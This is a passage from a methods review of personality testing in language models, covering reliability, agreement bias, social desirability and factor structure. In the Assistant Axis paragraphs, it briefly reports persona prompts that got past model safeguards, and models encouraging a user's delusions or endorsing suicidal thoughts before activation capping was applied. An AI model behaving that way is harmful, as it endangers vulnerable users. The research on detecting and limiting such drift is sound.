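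The models answered the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item inventory of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each prompt included the earlier questions and answers, except in a test that left them out. The researchers put the questions in 250 random orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each. They set the temperature to 0 in all but the reasoning experiment, so that differences between runs would come from these changes. They mainly measured the standard deviation (SD) of a model's answers to the same question.

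Larger models varied less, but the standard deviation (SD) still exceeded 0.3 on the five-point scale in models with over 400 billion parameters. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has an SD of 0.3. Some of the improvement with size may be a ceiling effect, because larger models gave more extreme answers and a model that answers 5 can't go higher.

Reasoning before answering made the answers less consistent. At a temperature of 0.6, answers from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more with reasoning on than off, and answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models varied more as reasoning effort increased. Yet with more reasoning, most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen models assigned a higher probability to the answers they gave. In their August 2025 preprint, the researchers suggest that answers varied because a model produced different justifications in different runs,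 which led it to different answers. A confident answer in one run is therefore poor evidence that the next run will give the same answer.

Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the context made the 19 smaller models much more variable and the four larger ones more consistent. Paraphrasing increased variability beyond what reordering caused in the four larger models, but had no significant effect on the smaller ones. Persona instructions had mixed effects, with a Buddhist monk persona giving steadier answers than the default assistant and a persona with schizophrenia giving less steady ones.

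Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the items to suit language models, turning "Is depressed, blue" into "Focuses on negative aspects". The rewritten questionnaires were about as unstable as the originals, so the human wording of the items doesn't explain the instability. In the preprint, they had found the rewritten questionnaires significantly less stable than the originals. They also reported there that reordering shifted scores by an average of 20 percent of the scale, while the conference abstract mentions only "large shifts".

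The study shows that single answers depend on irrelevant details, but their reliability also depends on how large the lasting differences between models are. With an error SD of 0.3, reliability is 1.00/(1.00 + 0.09) = .92 if those differences have an SD of 1.0, but 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09) = .31 if they have an SD of 0.2. Averaging the items on a scale reduces the error. If eight items each have an independent error SD of 0.3, their average has an error SD of 0.3/√8 = 0.11.

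### Why an earlier study found satisfactory reliability

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, concluded that GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models of that period were satisfactorily reliable. They gave the BFI in 2,500 settings, which combined five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two orders of the options. They judged GPT-3.5-Turbo reliable because its trait scores varied less across the settings (SDs of 0.3 to 0.4) than scores did across a large human sample (SDs of 0.7 to 0.9).

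The variation behind Huang and colleagues' verdict is no smaller than the figure that Tosato and colleagues took as a sign of instability, and it may be larger, since trait scores are averages of many items. Tosato and colleagues expected a model to give the same answer each time, whereas Huang and colleagues compared one model's changes between prompts with the differences between many people. Those changes are error, while differences between people are mostly what a test is supposed to detect, so this comparison doesn't yield a reliability coefficient either.

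The reliability of a single test in a random setting can be roughly estimated from an appendix to the study, which covers four models in a later revision. The models' average extraversion scores were 3.89, 3.58, 3.55 and 3.15, a variance of about 0.09. The variance between settings within a model averaged about 0.43, so the reliability for extraversion is about 0.09/(0.09 + 0.43) = .17. The same calculation gives about .03 for agreeableness and .31 for neuroticism. Four models are too few for a precise estimate, but these values are far below human ones. GPT-4-Turbo's standard deviations, at 0.72 to 0.87, were about as large as those of the human crowd.

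The averages over all 2,500 settings are much more dependable, because nearly all of this error cancels out. Huang and colleagues were therefore justified in reporting that the models have different average profiles. But the dependability of these averages doesn't extend to a score from giving a model one questionnaire once.

Their test of item order also compared averages. Mean openness was 4.51 in the original order and 4.39 across a hundred random orders, and none of the differences was significant. But if some orders raise a score and others lower it, the mean can stay the same while individual scores move, as they did in the AAAI study.

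Huang and colleagues also retested GPT-3.5-Turbo every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, a period that included one model update. They compared the highest and lowest score for each trait with its average, and only the highest agreeableness score differed significantly (4.37 against 4.20). This is good evidence that one model's average scores stayed stable for four months. In contrast, *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) used human retest reliability as a benchmark and found the models' scores highly volatile. Stable scores may also reflect a stable bias, since *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* found that the differences between models come mainly from response bias.

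### Stability within a conversation

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 finding that LLaMA-2-70B drifted from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. A questionnaire may not reveal such drift. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with strongly expressed personas rated themselves almost the same at turn 18 as at turn 6, with an average change of +0.20, but observer ratings of how strongly they expressed those personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the format of the prompt.

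Researchers can also track drift through a model's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions under five system prompts for each of 275 characters. A judge model removed answers that didn't express the character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest.

The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as a bard or a ghost to ones such as a consultant or a reviewer. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme characters, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the consultant end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end on the next nine directions. They defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over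 the other characters, which points in a similar direction to the main one.

To measure drift, researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The tested models stayed near the Assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

This movement looks more like a reaction to the situation than a gradual buildup over the conversation. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variance in how far it moved from its previous position. In one example, Qwen, playing a broker of insider information, moved back toward the Assistant after several ordinary requests for explanations. It then refused a harmful request in half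 of the runs. But a user's latest message depends on what came before, so these figures don't rule out a cumulative effect.

Lu and colleagues limited the movement with activation capping. They set a minimum τ for the activation's position along the axis v and corrected any activation h that fell below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along v. If v = (1, 0) and τ = 3, an activation of (1, 4) becomes (3, 4), while (5, 4) stays the same. The researchers capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that used a persona to get round the models' safeguards, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. In replayed conversations, capping also stopped Qwen from encouraging a user's delusions and Llama from endorsing a user's suicidal thoughts.

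This is strong evidence that the axis affects behaviour. But the axis measures how much a model resembles its default character, not how extraverted or agreeable it is, and a model could become more talkative while staying at the same point on the axis. The users were simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier model.

### How much a trait may change with context

People also express their traits differently in different situations. An outgoing person is quieter at a funeral than at a party, and we still call her outgoing if she is livelier than most people at both. A model can likewise change its manner when a user is grieving and still count as having a trait.

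Whether a change in scores counts as error depends on what caused it. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write a short story before taking the BFI. Its neuroticism averaged 2.42 after a story about depression and 2.00 after one about calmness. Its extraversion was 3.24 after the depressing story and 3.59 after one about fun. A person's answers might well move in the same directions. But the theory of extraversion gives no reason for scores to change when the answer options are relabeled from 1–5 to I–V, so such a change counts as error.

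Even a sensible reaction to context can undermine a comparison between models if some react more than others, as in the example of the librarian and the nightclub host. In generalizability theory, this is an interaction between model and context, and an evaluator can estimate it in the same way as the interaction between model and prompt. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) correlated the personal values that simulated characters expressed after conversations on different topics. All the models preserved the characters' rank order less well than humans preserve theirs, although the comparison favoured the models.

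### A minimum set of repetitions

The number of repetitions a test needs depends on the variances, so no fixed number suits every test. The following design is large enough to estimate the variances and show whether more repetitions are needed.

| What to repeat | Minimum | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, meaning models or characters, whichever the claim is about | 20 | σ²m, and Cronbach's alpha for each scale |
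| Prompts that differ in instruction, item wording, option labels and item order | 10 | σ²p, σ²mp, and the generalizability coefficient with its interval |
| Runs of each prompt, at the temperature used in practice | 3 | σ²e |
| Sessions, some weeks apart, if the provider may update the model | 2 | Retest correlation and change in the mean |
| Points in a conversation | The opening, and turn 15 of both a practical and an emotional conversation | Correlation and change in the mean, for self-ratings and observer ratings |

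Hung cites conventional thresholds of .70 for research and .80 for decisions about an individual case. If the coefficient falls short, the formula gives the number of additional prompts needed. A claim about a model's level should also come with the index of dependability.

To test a claim about steering, the evaluator should run the same prompts with and without the intervention and compute the change for each prompt. Suppose a vector raises extraversion by an average of 0.5 points over ten prompts. If the changes have an SD of 0.1, the effect hardly depends on the wording. If the SD is 0.8, the vector probably lowers the score for some prompts, and an evaluator who tried only one prompt could have reported a large increase or a decrease. The evaluator should also repeat the check with vectors extracted from different sets of prompts.

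## Separating a trait from a habit of agreeing

A personality score can be consistent across repeated tests and still reflect only a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Psychologists call this habit acquiescence and detect it by including statements that describe opposite ends of a trait. A sociable respondent should agree with "Am the life of the party" and disagree with "Don't talk a lot", but someone who agrees out of habit will agree with both.

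### Splitting a score into trait and bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff turn this idea into a formula in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They write the answer x to a single item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response bias, and e is noise specific to the item. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Apart from noise, the answer is therefore θ + b on a forward-keyed item and 2m − θ + b on a reverse-keyed one. A higher trait level raises the first answer and lowers the second, but a higher bias raises both.

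Let F be the respondent's mean answer to the forward-keyed items and R the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any rescoring. Subtracting R from F cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose two respondents take an extraversion test.

| Respondent | F | R | Trait θ | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 | 8.0/2 − 3 = 1.0 |
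| B | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3 + 2.4/2 = 4.2 | 6.0/2 − 3 = 0 |

A test with only forward-keyed items would give both A and B a score of 4.2. But A is barely above the midpoint on extraversion and mostly just agrees, while B is clearly extraverted.

Many inventories contain some reverse-keyed items, but not exactly half. If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the average score after the usual rescoring is θ + (1 − 2p)b, so the bias cancels only when p is 0.5. On the IPIP scale for emotional stability, where p is 0.8, a respondent who answers 5 to everything has θ = 3 and b = 2 and scores 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.8 per item, which gives the total of 18 that made such a respondent look anxious. In the BFI, 16 of the 44 items are reverse-keyed, which leaves about a quarter of the bias in the average score.

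### What the correlation between forward and reverse items shows

The same logic works for a group. Assume that trait and bias are independent across respondents, with variances σ²θ and σ²b, and that each mean covers enough items for the noise to average out. F and R then both have a variance of σ²θ + σ²b, and their covariance is σ²b − σ²θ. The correlation between them is

ρ = (σ²b − σ²θ) / (σ²b + σ²θ)

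Adding 1 to ρ and dividing by 2 leaves σ²b/(σ²θ + σ²b), the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

If respondents differ only in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, so ρ is −1 and the bias share is 0. If they differ only in bias, ρ is +1 and the share is 1. Any remaining noise pulls ρ toward 0 and the estimated share toward one half.

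### Results from 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary ones. They presented each item in a fresh conversation, with no persona, and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. Between 40 and 60 percent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

In people, the correlation between mean answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items ranged from −.69 for agreeableness to −.82 for neuroticism. In models, it was positive for every trait, from +.61 for agreeableness to +.81 for extraversion. Bias therefore accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 percent of those between models. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but when they were left out, the correlations fell only slightly and were still between +.55 and +.74.

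One possible explanation is that models handle negation poorly, since many reverse-keyed items contain "not" or "don't". When the researchers left out reverse-keyed items with negations, the correlations changed by no more than .08.

They then added 24 instruments on risk-taking, including questionnaires and choices between gambles, for which they had answers from 1,507 people. A gamble task can have the same flaw as a questionnaire. If the risky option is always labelled B, a model that tends to choose B will look like a risk-taker. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items ranged from none to half, and the higher it was, the less consistent the models' answers seemed. Its correlation with the average correlation between items was −.95 for models and −.41 for people.

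This follows from the formula, because two forward-keyed items share both the trait θ and the bias b, so their answers have a covariance of σ²θ + σ²b. After rescoring, a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item have a covariance of σ²θ − σ²b, which is negative when the bias variance is larger than the trait variance. In instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers correlated .61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha was .85 to .96, which would normally count as good reliability. In balanced instruments the average correlation fell to about zero, and in one gamble task alpha was −.52.

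Because of this pattern, a model can get one personality profile from its forward-keyed items and a different one from its reverse-keyed items, so a tester could manufacture a profile by choosing items. Respondent A, for example, scores 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 2.2 on the reverse-keyed items after rescoring. In the study, the gaps between the two scores were larger for risk-taking than for personality, and they remained substantial even in leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

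Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the open-weight models, the correlation between bias size and the logarithm of parameter count was between −.14 and −.25 and wasn't significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

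### How far the result extends

Like reliability, the bias share depends on how much the respondents differ in the trait. Suppose that among some models, bias has a standard deviation of 0.4 and trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.2. The bias share is then 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04) = 80 percent. If the same models play personas whose trait levels have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the bias doesn't change, the share falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 1.00) = 14 percent. A high share among default models may therefore mean that their biases are large, that their traits are similar, or both. Developers train most assistants toward a similar helpful character, so their traits may well be similar.

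Results with personas fit this explanation. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires as real Lithuanian employees, whose profiles they put in the prompt. The correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items was negative in all 31 models they checked, as it should be when content drives the answers. They also measured agreement with a balanced index, which averages forward and reverse answers as b does. On average the models exceeded the human sample by only 0.24 human standard deviations, with a range from −0.54 to +1.26. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because these questionnaires concerned attitudes to change at work and the models saw all the items at once, which makes it easier to answer consistently.

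A persona doesn't guarantee this result. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up audit, also tested what it calls decision models and found that most had larger agreement biases than the language model GPT-5.4-mini. It reports that Microsoft-Decision-1 gave almost the same answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, with a gap of 0.21 compared with 2.00 in people.

The study by Meyer and colleagues is thus strong evidence against ranking default models by their questionnaire scores, but it has little bearing on steering. It treated each model as one respondent in one state. A steering study compares a model with itself, so any bias b that stays the same before and after the intervention cancels when the two scores are subtracted. Even a forward-only test then gives the right change in θ, as long as the answers haven't reached the end of the scale. The result can be wrong if the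 intervention also changes b, and the study did not test whether this happens.

Two less important limits are the temperature setting and the choice of models. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so a model with a slight preference for "agree" would choose it every time, which could exaggerate its bias. But the link between reverse-keyed items and consistency persisted when they used the probabilities of the answer options instead of a single answer. The panel also included only ten proprietary models, too few for firm conclusions about frontier systems, and half of the panel had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer.

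Models may still have individual differences beyond bias. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as arousal and morality. They separated a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings from its reactions to particular words, which accounted for 16.9 percent of the variance on average. A model's reactions on one quality were easier to predict from its own reactions on other qualities than from those of other models. It is still unknown whether such patterns amount to anything like a personality or predict what a model does.

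### Which way the bias points

Meyer and colleagues found models on both sides of zero, whereas we would expect nearly all of them to lean toward "yes" if models simply inherited a human habit of agreeing or learned to please users. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reports a similar result with logic questions, such as whether someone who is probably at a party might be there. Most of its 29 models had a fixed preference, some for "yes" and others for "no". Only nine beat chance when the researchers scored each model on whichever answer it got right less often.

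An earlier study seemed to show a consistent tendency to answer "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models binary questions about legal texts and varied the phrasing. In English, GPT-4o chose the first of two neutral labels, such as "valid" over "void", for 2,129 of 3,394 questions. When asked whether that label applied, it said "yes" only 1,249 times. The other models shifted in the same direction, but the German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. The models also gave many "no" answers when asked whether they disagreed, and Braun concluded that models favour the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

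We might draw a different conclusion from Braun's own counts if we treat "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" as forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. An unbiased respondent who says "yes" to 40 percent of the "agree" questions should say "yes" to 60 percent of the "disagree" questions, so the two rates should add up to 100 percent.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
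|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98 |

By this measure, four of the five models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o is close to neutral. The conclusions differ because Braun compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of times the model had chosen the second label, even though "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first label. Braun used only legal texts and one version of each phrasing, so these counts aren't enough to tell which tendency would appear in a personality test. They do show how easily an unbalanced comparison can reverse the sign of a bias.

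A negative b may also be a reaction to content. A model that denies having feelings could reject both "Get stressed out easily" and "Am relaxed most of the time", which the formula would count as a habit of disagreeing. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, and a single dimension explained 47.1 percent of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Models that scored high on this dimension tended to agree more with statements about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. However, six properties of the items, including inner experience and social desirability, explained only 22 percent of the variation in how closely items followed the dimension.

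In steering by prompt, an instruction such as "You are an outgoing person" casts the model as a person as well as making it outgoing. The model may then start accepting statements about feelings in both directions, which would raise b along with θ.

### Social desirability counts as trait

Respondents may also choose the answers that make them look good, which the formula doesn't detect and balanced keying can't correct. Someone who wants to seem calm will agree with "Am relaxed most of the time" and disagree with "Get stressed out easily", as a calm person would. Suppose a model would average 2.9 on forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.1 on reverse-keyed ones if it weren't trying to make a good impression, but averages 2.0 and 4.0 because it is. The estimate of θ falls from 2.9 to 2.0, and b stays at 0.

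Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, documented social desirability bias in models from 2023 and early 2024. They gave the models a 100-item Big Five inventory, either one item at a time or in batches. With 20 items per batch instead of one, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74. Across the five traits, scores moved in the desirable direction by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. GPT-4 needed only five items to recognise a personality test more than 90 percent of the time, and telling it that it was taking one had about the same effect as asking five questions together.

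Salecha and colleagues also rewrote the inventory so that every item was reverse-keyed. The shift fell by about half, to 0.54 human standard deviations, so a habit of agreeing can't explain all of it. But the rewritten items contained negations, which may have changed how the model processed them.

More recent models still change their answers to make a good impression when told to. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families, using 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. The models answered each questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait.

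The researchers then put the same 60 statements into 30 pairs. Each pair combined statements about different traits that were about equally desirable, and the model had to say which was more accurate. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The pairs recovered the personas' intended profiles somewhat less well, although most correlations with those profiles stayed at .50 or higher. Part of this loss may come from having 30 answers to score instead of 60. The study shows what models do when told to fake, which may differ from how much they distort their answers unprompted.

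A steering vector for extraversion could raise a model's score by making it agree with more statements. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had a steered model pick five of ten statements, half of them extraverted and half introverted. A habit of agreeing can't affect the result, because the model always picks five. But "I make friends easily" is more flattering than "I have little to say", so a vector that made the model present itself well could also raise the number of extraverted choices.

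### Reporting a steering effect

A steering study should use equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for each trait, and report the changes in θ and b separately:

Δθ = (ΔF − ΔR)/2

Δb = (ΔF + ΔR)/2

Suppose an unsteered model averages 3.4 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 2.6 on reverse-keyed ones, so θ is 3.4 and b is 0. Three vectors each raise the forward mean to 4.2.

| Vector | F after steering | R after steering | Δθ | Δb |
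|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the trait | 4.2 | 1.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Changes agreement | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Changes both | 4.2 | 2.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

With forward-keyed items alone, all three vectors would seem to raise extraversion by 0.8. The vector that changes only agreement would also lower the emotional stability total by 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 points, so a researcher might report that it made the model more anxious.

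Both changes should have confidence intervals computed over several prompts. A Δb near zero is good evidence that agreement didn't produce the effect, provided neither mean was close to 1 or 5. If a large bias has already pushed the forward mean to 4.9, the vector can hardly raise it further, and Δθ will be too small.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), models answered each questionnaire with the options ordered both from high to low and from low to high. Averaging over both orders corrects for a preference for whichever option comes first, but not for a habit of agreeing, because a model that agrees with every statement will do so in either order. Meyer and colleagues likewise found that flipping the scale for all items left their result intact. They suggest flipping it for only half of the items, which might separate trait from bias without requiring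 new statements, but nobody has tested this.

The split into θ and b also misses changes in how extreme the answers are. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that language models use the ends of the scale less than people do, and a vector might only make a model more emphatic. If it doubled every answer's distance from the midpoint, extraversion would go from 3.5 to 4.0 and neuroticism from 2.5 to 2.0, with b unchanged at 0. An evaluator can check for this by measuring all five traits. If they all move away from the midpoint in proportion to where they started, a change in emphasis explains the result better than a change in extraversion.

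To check for social desirability bias, the evaluator can repeat the test with pairs of equally desirable statements, swapping the left and right statements in half of the pairs. If the vector raises extraversion on rating scales but not in the matched pairs, it may only have made the model describe itself more favourably.

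## Checking that the items form the dimensions they are named for

A test that corrects for agreement can still include items about things a model never does. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, argue that items such as "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around" don't apply to language models. A chatbot has no belongings and attends no parties, so its answers to these items can't describe its behavior.

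Test developers usually check this before collecting any answers, by asking experts how relevant each item is to the trait, given who will take the test. If eight of ten experts call an item relevant, its content validity index is .80. Developers rewrite or drop items with a low index. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, July 2026) assessed the content validity of five candidate Big Five inventories. Items adapted for language models could reach sufficient content validity, but the original items written for humans did not.

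*LMLPA* (2024) used the definitions of the five traits and earlier research on measuring personality from language to build an inventory adapted for language models. An adapted extraversion item might ask whether the model brings up new topics in a conversation. But a reworded inventory is a new test, so the evidence that people's answers form five dimensions no longer applies to it. Rewriting items to suit models also doesn't guarantee better measurement, since the items that Tosato and colleagues rewrote were about as unstable as the originals.

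Whether an item applies depends on the respondent. A model playing a nightclub host can sensibly answer "I like to go to parties", because the host goes to parties, but the default Assistant cannot. A steering vector that makes the Assistant agree with this item may have made it more sociable, or may only have made it talk as if it were a person.

### From correlations to factors

Once the content is acceptable, the evaluator can use factor analysis to check whether items written for the same trait vary together. For example, 500 respondents might rate "Am the life of the party", "Start conversations", "Get stressed out easily" and "Worry about things".

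1. The analyst correlates each item with every other item across respondents. Say the two sociability items correlate .64, the two worry items also correlate .64, and the other four pairs correlate 0.
2. The analyst looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could produce these correlations. An item's loading is the strength of a factor's effect on the answer. If two items depend on one factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of .8 explain a correlation of .64.
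3. The analyst decides how many factors to keep. Each candidate has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it accounts for, counted in items. Here the eigenvalues are 1.64, 1.64, 0.36 and 0.36. A common rule keeps those above 1, which leaves two factors.
4. The analyst usually rotates the factors so that each item loads on as few of them as possible, and then names each factor after the items that load on it.

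If all six pairs had correlated .64, the eigenvalues would be 2.92, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.36, and only one factor would remain. The test couldn't measure sociability separately from worry, even if it reported a score for each.

This is an exploratory analysis, in which any item may load on any factor. A confirmatory analysis starts from a prediction, for instance that "Worry about things" does not load on extraversion, and measures how closely the predicted correlations match the observed ones. The CFI, a common measure of fit, compares the prediction with a model in which no items are related, and its best value is 1. The RMSEA, another common measure, measures the remaining misfit, so lower values are better. Researchers conventionally ask for a CFI of at least .95 and an RMSEA of at most .06.

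### What has to match before comparing two groups

Comparing models with people requires measurement invariance, meaning that respondents with the same level of a trait give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. The answer x to an item depends on the trait θ as follows:

x = a + λθ + e

Here λ is the loading, e is the error, and a is the intercept, the answer expected from someone with an average level of the trait (θ = 0). Researchers test for invariance in steps, and each step requires one more part of this equation to match.

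| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and the items that belong to each | Saying that the test has the same dimensions in both groups |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing how strongly the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing average scores, as in "this model is more extraverted than most people" |
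| Residual | Also the error variances | Treating scores as equally precise in both groups |

At each step, the researchers check how much worse the model fits. *Comparisons of the Factor Structure and Measurement Invariance* accepts a change of less than .01 in the CFI and .015 in the RMSEA. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, scale scores cannot be compared if even configural invariance fails.

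Suppose a person and a model are equally extraverted, but the person answers 4 to "I like to go to parties" and the model answers 2 because it doesn't go to parties. If the other nine items on the scale work the same way for both, the model's average is 0.2 points lower. This is a failure of scalar invariance, which is also common among people. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites a study of 19 countries in which a short Big Five questionnaire reached configural and metric invariance but not full scalar invariance. Rankings of countries by average extraversion are therefore doubtful, and ranking chatbots against people requires at least as much evidence.

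A steering study makes the same kind of comparison, between answers before and after the intervention. If a vector raises the trait by Δθ, each item should change by λΔθ, where λ is the item's loading. Suppose four extraversion items have equal loadings and their average rises by 0.5. If each item rises by about 0.5, the trait itself looks to have changed. If "Am the life of the party" rises by 2 and the other three don't change, the average still rises by 0.5, but the vector has changed only one answer. Researchers should therefore report the change in every item as well as in the total.

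### Personas as respondents

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023, published at a conference in 2025), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They first gave the models the 50-item IPIP inventory without personas and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people. The models agreed with opposite statements more than people typically do. This bias, called b in the previous section, was about 0.3 for GPT-4 and up to 0.75 for the other two, compared with nearly zero for the average person. Even GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89 percent of the people.

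They then used the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the BFI, with 100 short personas, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga. The models answered each item in a new conversation, and then again with the earlier items and answers in view. Without a persona, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a temperature of 1, so those items had no variation to correlate. The researchers therefore also ran a version in which they fixed the model's answer to the first item and let it answer the other 59.

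In human data, the BFI-2 items form five clear blocks, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items at opposite ends of each dimension. None of the models produced this pattern in any version. GPT-4's answers separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items to a limited extent, and Llama 2's answers formed two dimensions instead of five when its first answer was fixed.

The table gives Cronbach's alpha and the CFI for three confirmatory models, using the personas with earlier answers in view. The first model treats each trait as one factor, the second splits each trait into three narrower facets, and the third fits all five traits together.

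| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .94 | .49 | .61 | .32 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 | .39 | .36 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 | .55 | .58 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 | .71 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst fit for all five traits, which illustrates why Sühr and colleagues consider reliability coefficients meaningless unless the factor model fits.

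The human data also miss the threshold of .95 in every column. When the researchers who developed the BFI-2 added a factor for the habit of agreeing, the human fit became acceptable or nearly so, but the same analysis of the language models' answers produced no solution. The evidence against the language models is the gap between their fit and the human fit, and part of that gap may come from sample size. A sample of 100 is small for 60 items, and small samples tend to make even a correct factor model fit badly. Sühr and colleagues could have measured this effect by drawing random groups of 100 people from their large human sample and fitting the same factor model to each. The human figure for all five traits also comes from the IPIP inventory rather than the BFI-2.

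Serapio-García and colleagues had better results with similar personas, including higher alphas. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the 300-item test used in that study may work better, or that its PaLM models may be better at simulating people. Sühr and colleagues tested only three models, all from 2023, so their result may not hold for current ones.

### Repeated runs as respondents

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, used no personas and treated repeated runs of one model as a population. They collected 401 responses each from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, at random temperatures between 0 and 1, and compared the usable ones with answers from 365 people in the UK. The questionnaires were the HEXACO-60, which has six dimensions, including honesty-humility, and the 42-item Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which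 covers psychopathy, sadistic cruelty and two forms of entitlement.

GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in all 401 runs, so the researchers had to exclude it from the factor analysis. For the other two models, answers to the items on the dark scale shared too little variance to analyse. On the HEXACO-60, the human sample fitted the expected structure only moderately well, with a CFI of .75. The confirmatory analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 between factors for GPT-3.5 Turbo and found no solution for GPT-4. In the exploratory analysis, the first factor for both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, as one might expect if a response habit drove the answers.

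GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for honesty-humility and psychopathy correlated at +.41, whereas in people the correlation was −.57. Honesty and psychopathy are so unlikely to rise together that the scores probably don't measure the traits they are named for. Average scores alone would not have shown this problem. The model scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, for example, and a safety team that saw only that result might have taken it as a warning.

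Factor analysis relies on lasting differences between test-takers, and repeated runs of one model have none. Similarly, we wouldn't expect to find six dimensions if one person took the test 401 times. The design used by Peereboom and colleagues therefore can't support their conclusion that these traits may not exist in language models at all.

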